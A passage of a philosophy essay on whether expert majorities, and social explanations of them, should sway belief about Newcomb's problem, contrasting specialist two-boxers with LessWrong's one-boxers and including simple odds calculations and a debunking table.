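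If the question is more like the one about holes, Kornblith would instead advise everyone to suspend judgement, because he thinks that informal philosophy has no record of steady progress and that its experts' opinions therefore deserve little trust. He concludes that he himself isn't justified in believing a theory of knowledge he has defended for years. Two-boxers would then get little support from being in the majority, but one-boxers would be no more entitled to their own view.

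Someone who suspends judgement still has to choose. If she hedges in the way Shulman described, she will take one box at the usual payoffs. So will someone who defers to the specialists, unless their majority makes her almost certain of causal decision theory (CDT). Kornblith's argument could therefore change a one-boxer's beliefs without changing her choice.

There may also be no fact for the experts to discover. Kelly mentions that some philosophers think the persistent disagreement about decision problems supports expressivism, roughly the view that calling a choice rational expresses an attitude towards it instead of describing a fact. If they are right, agreement about Newcomb's problem may be closer to agreement about fashion.

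### Whether the majority needed Lewis

Two-boxing would probably have found able defenders without David Lewis. Nozick had already made the central point about dominance, and Gibbard and Harper's paper was circulating three years before Lewis published on the subject. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis described his own side's theory as Gibbard and Harper's "or something similar". Skyrms and Sobel had their own versions of CDT, and Jeffrey and Eells recommended two boxes while rejecting CDT. Not all of them worked independently, since Gibbard and Harper were developing Stalnaker's idea, but the loss of any one of them would hardly have ended the view. It is much harder to say whether two-boxing would still have persuaded three-quarters of specialists.

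Kornblith's test for Gödel was stricter, because it kept the proof the same and asked whether experts could easily have rejected it. For Newcomb's problem, we don't need to imagine such experts, because about a fifth of specialists know the arguments for two-boxing and reject them. No comparable share of logicians rejects Gödel's proof. LessWrong also roughly resembles Kelly's imagined world of one-boxers on a small scale, though most of its readers had learned the case for two-boxing mainly from people who opposed it. The specialists' majority therefore seems sturdier than a fashion in lapels but much less sturdy than agreement on a proof.

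A majority is also weaker evidence if its members influenced each other. Suppose each specialist has a 55% chance of being right and makes up her mind independently. A 35 to 10 split then multiplies the odds that two-boxing is right by

(0.55 / 0.45)^25 ≈ 150

Suppose instead that the specialists come in groups of five, and each group shares its teacher's opinion. The 45 specialists then count as only nine independent opinions, split 7 to 2, and the multiplier falls to (0.55 / 0.45)^5, or about 2.7. Someone who began undecided would end up 73% confident in two-boxing instead of over 99%.

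The first calculation would give even stronger support to LessWrong's majority for one-boxing, but nobody should find the result convincing. If each reader had only a 51% chance of being right, the site's margin of 648 votes would multiply the odds for one-boxing by more than a hundred billion.

### When a social cause undermines a belief

Philosophers use "debunking" to mean trying to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. A critic might try to debunk CDT by arguing that philosophers accept it because people who accepted it got jobs. On this argument, they would have accepted it whether or not it was true, so their acceptance is no evidence that it is true.

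The debunking argument works only if the majority view would otherwise be evidence for CDT. If Kelly's original view is right and only the arguments matter, the fact that most specialists accept CDT was never evidence for it, so a social explanation of why they accept it would not weaken the case for CDT. A critic who uses this argument must therefore first agree with Kornblith.

The critic then has to show that the social cause would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. Homophily is a good candidate, since a panel that favours its own side does so whichever side is right. Training is a weaker candidate, because teachers pass on arguments along with their opinions, and if the arguments persuaded the students, their quality presumably made some difference. Incentives can even support the majority view. Journals that reward new counterexamples give philosophers a reason to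 look for faults in CDT, and a theory that survives such a search deserves more trust than one that nobody attacks.

We are often unsure how much a social cause contributed. Suppose you start out undecided, and you think a field guided by arguments has a five-in-six chance of producing a majority for the right answer, while a field guided by social pressure is equally likely to favour either.

| Chance that social pressure guided the field | How confident you should be that the majority is right |
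|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even if you were certain that social pressure produced the majority view, you would only go back to being undecided, with no new reason to think the majority was wrong.

The critic also has to establish the cause without assuming an answer to the disputed question. Kornblith imagines that kidnappers have forced many of a field's experts to profess a view at gunpoint. We could discover the kidnapping without knowing anything about the subject, and then ignore those experts. But we can't call people biased just because they disagree with us. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* explains that a peer's disagreement calls our reasoning into question, so we can't use that reasoning to dismiss the peer. Otherwise we could dismiss any number of peers the same way, and even experts who know far more than we do.

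This condition is surprisingly hard to meet. In the experiments on untrained people, for example, we would need to know which answer is right to tell whether the extra questions cleared up a confusion or created a distraction, so neither side can use the result to debunk the other. Learning that philosophers answer differently when they are anonymous would be more useful, because we could establish that without taking a side. Evidence that dissenters got fewer jobs than other philosophers with equally good records would also help, provided we could judge the records without relying on a view about CDT.

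Even if a critic meets both conditions, the usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If a department had tossed a coin in 1980 to decide which theory to teach, and got CDT, its graduates' opinions would reflect the coin toss and be no evidence about Newcomb's problem. But the dominance argument would be as good as it was before, and a graduate who heard about the coin could re-examine the argument.

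She shouldn't be as confident as she was, though. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the general difficulty. If you learn that a bias or a drug has distorted your reasoning, it seems you should revise your opinion considerably, yet your original evidence may still strongly support it. Whether you revise it or keep it, you seem to be ignoring something you know. The graduate has an additional problem, because she learned how to judge such arguments in the department that tossed the coin. She would do well to go over the arguments with a capable one-boxer who studied elsewhere.

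### Debunking the one-boxers

The same argument applies to LessWrong, where one of the conditions is easier to meet because anyone can check Shulman's point about the site's one-sided posts without deciding who is right. If readers one-box because Yudkowsky wrote persuasively and everyone around them agreed, they would probably do so even if one-boxing were a mistake, so their near-unanimity would be poor evidence for one-boxing.

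But social influence can't be the whole explanation, since most of Veritasium's audience also chose one box. It wouldn't refute his arguments either. The point about AI systems that rewrite their own code would be no stronger or weaker than before, just like the dominance argument after the coin toss.

Commenters on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* tried to debunk both sides. One thought two-boxing appeals to people who like to see themselves as rational, which would explain its popularity with atheists and philosophers. Another thought LessWrong's readers were too fond of badly posed problems, and described one-boxing as giving in to the predictor's supposed power. Both may be right about what attracts people to each view, but neither gave an independent reason to think the attraction leads people astray. Someone who prides herself on being rational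 might reason badly to protect her self-image, or she might take more care than most. Shafir and Tversky's "quasi-magical thinking" has the same defect when used as an argument against one-boxers.

If one-boxers and two-boxers applied debunking to both groups alike, each would lose some of the reassurance they get from their own side. A one-boxer might dismiss the specialists because of how departments hire, yet still feel reassured that nearly everyone on LessWrong agrees with her. A two-boxer who dismisses LessWrong as a group of fans might still trust a majority that learned the subject from a few teachers and textbooks. With debunking applied evenly, the LessWrong readers who were 99% sure of one-boxing would have to rest that confidence mainly on the argument that one-boxers end up richer, which Lewis thought two-boxers could consistently reject.
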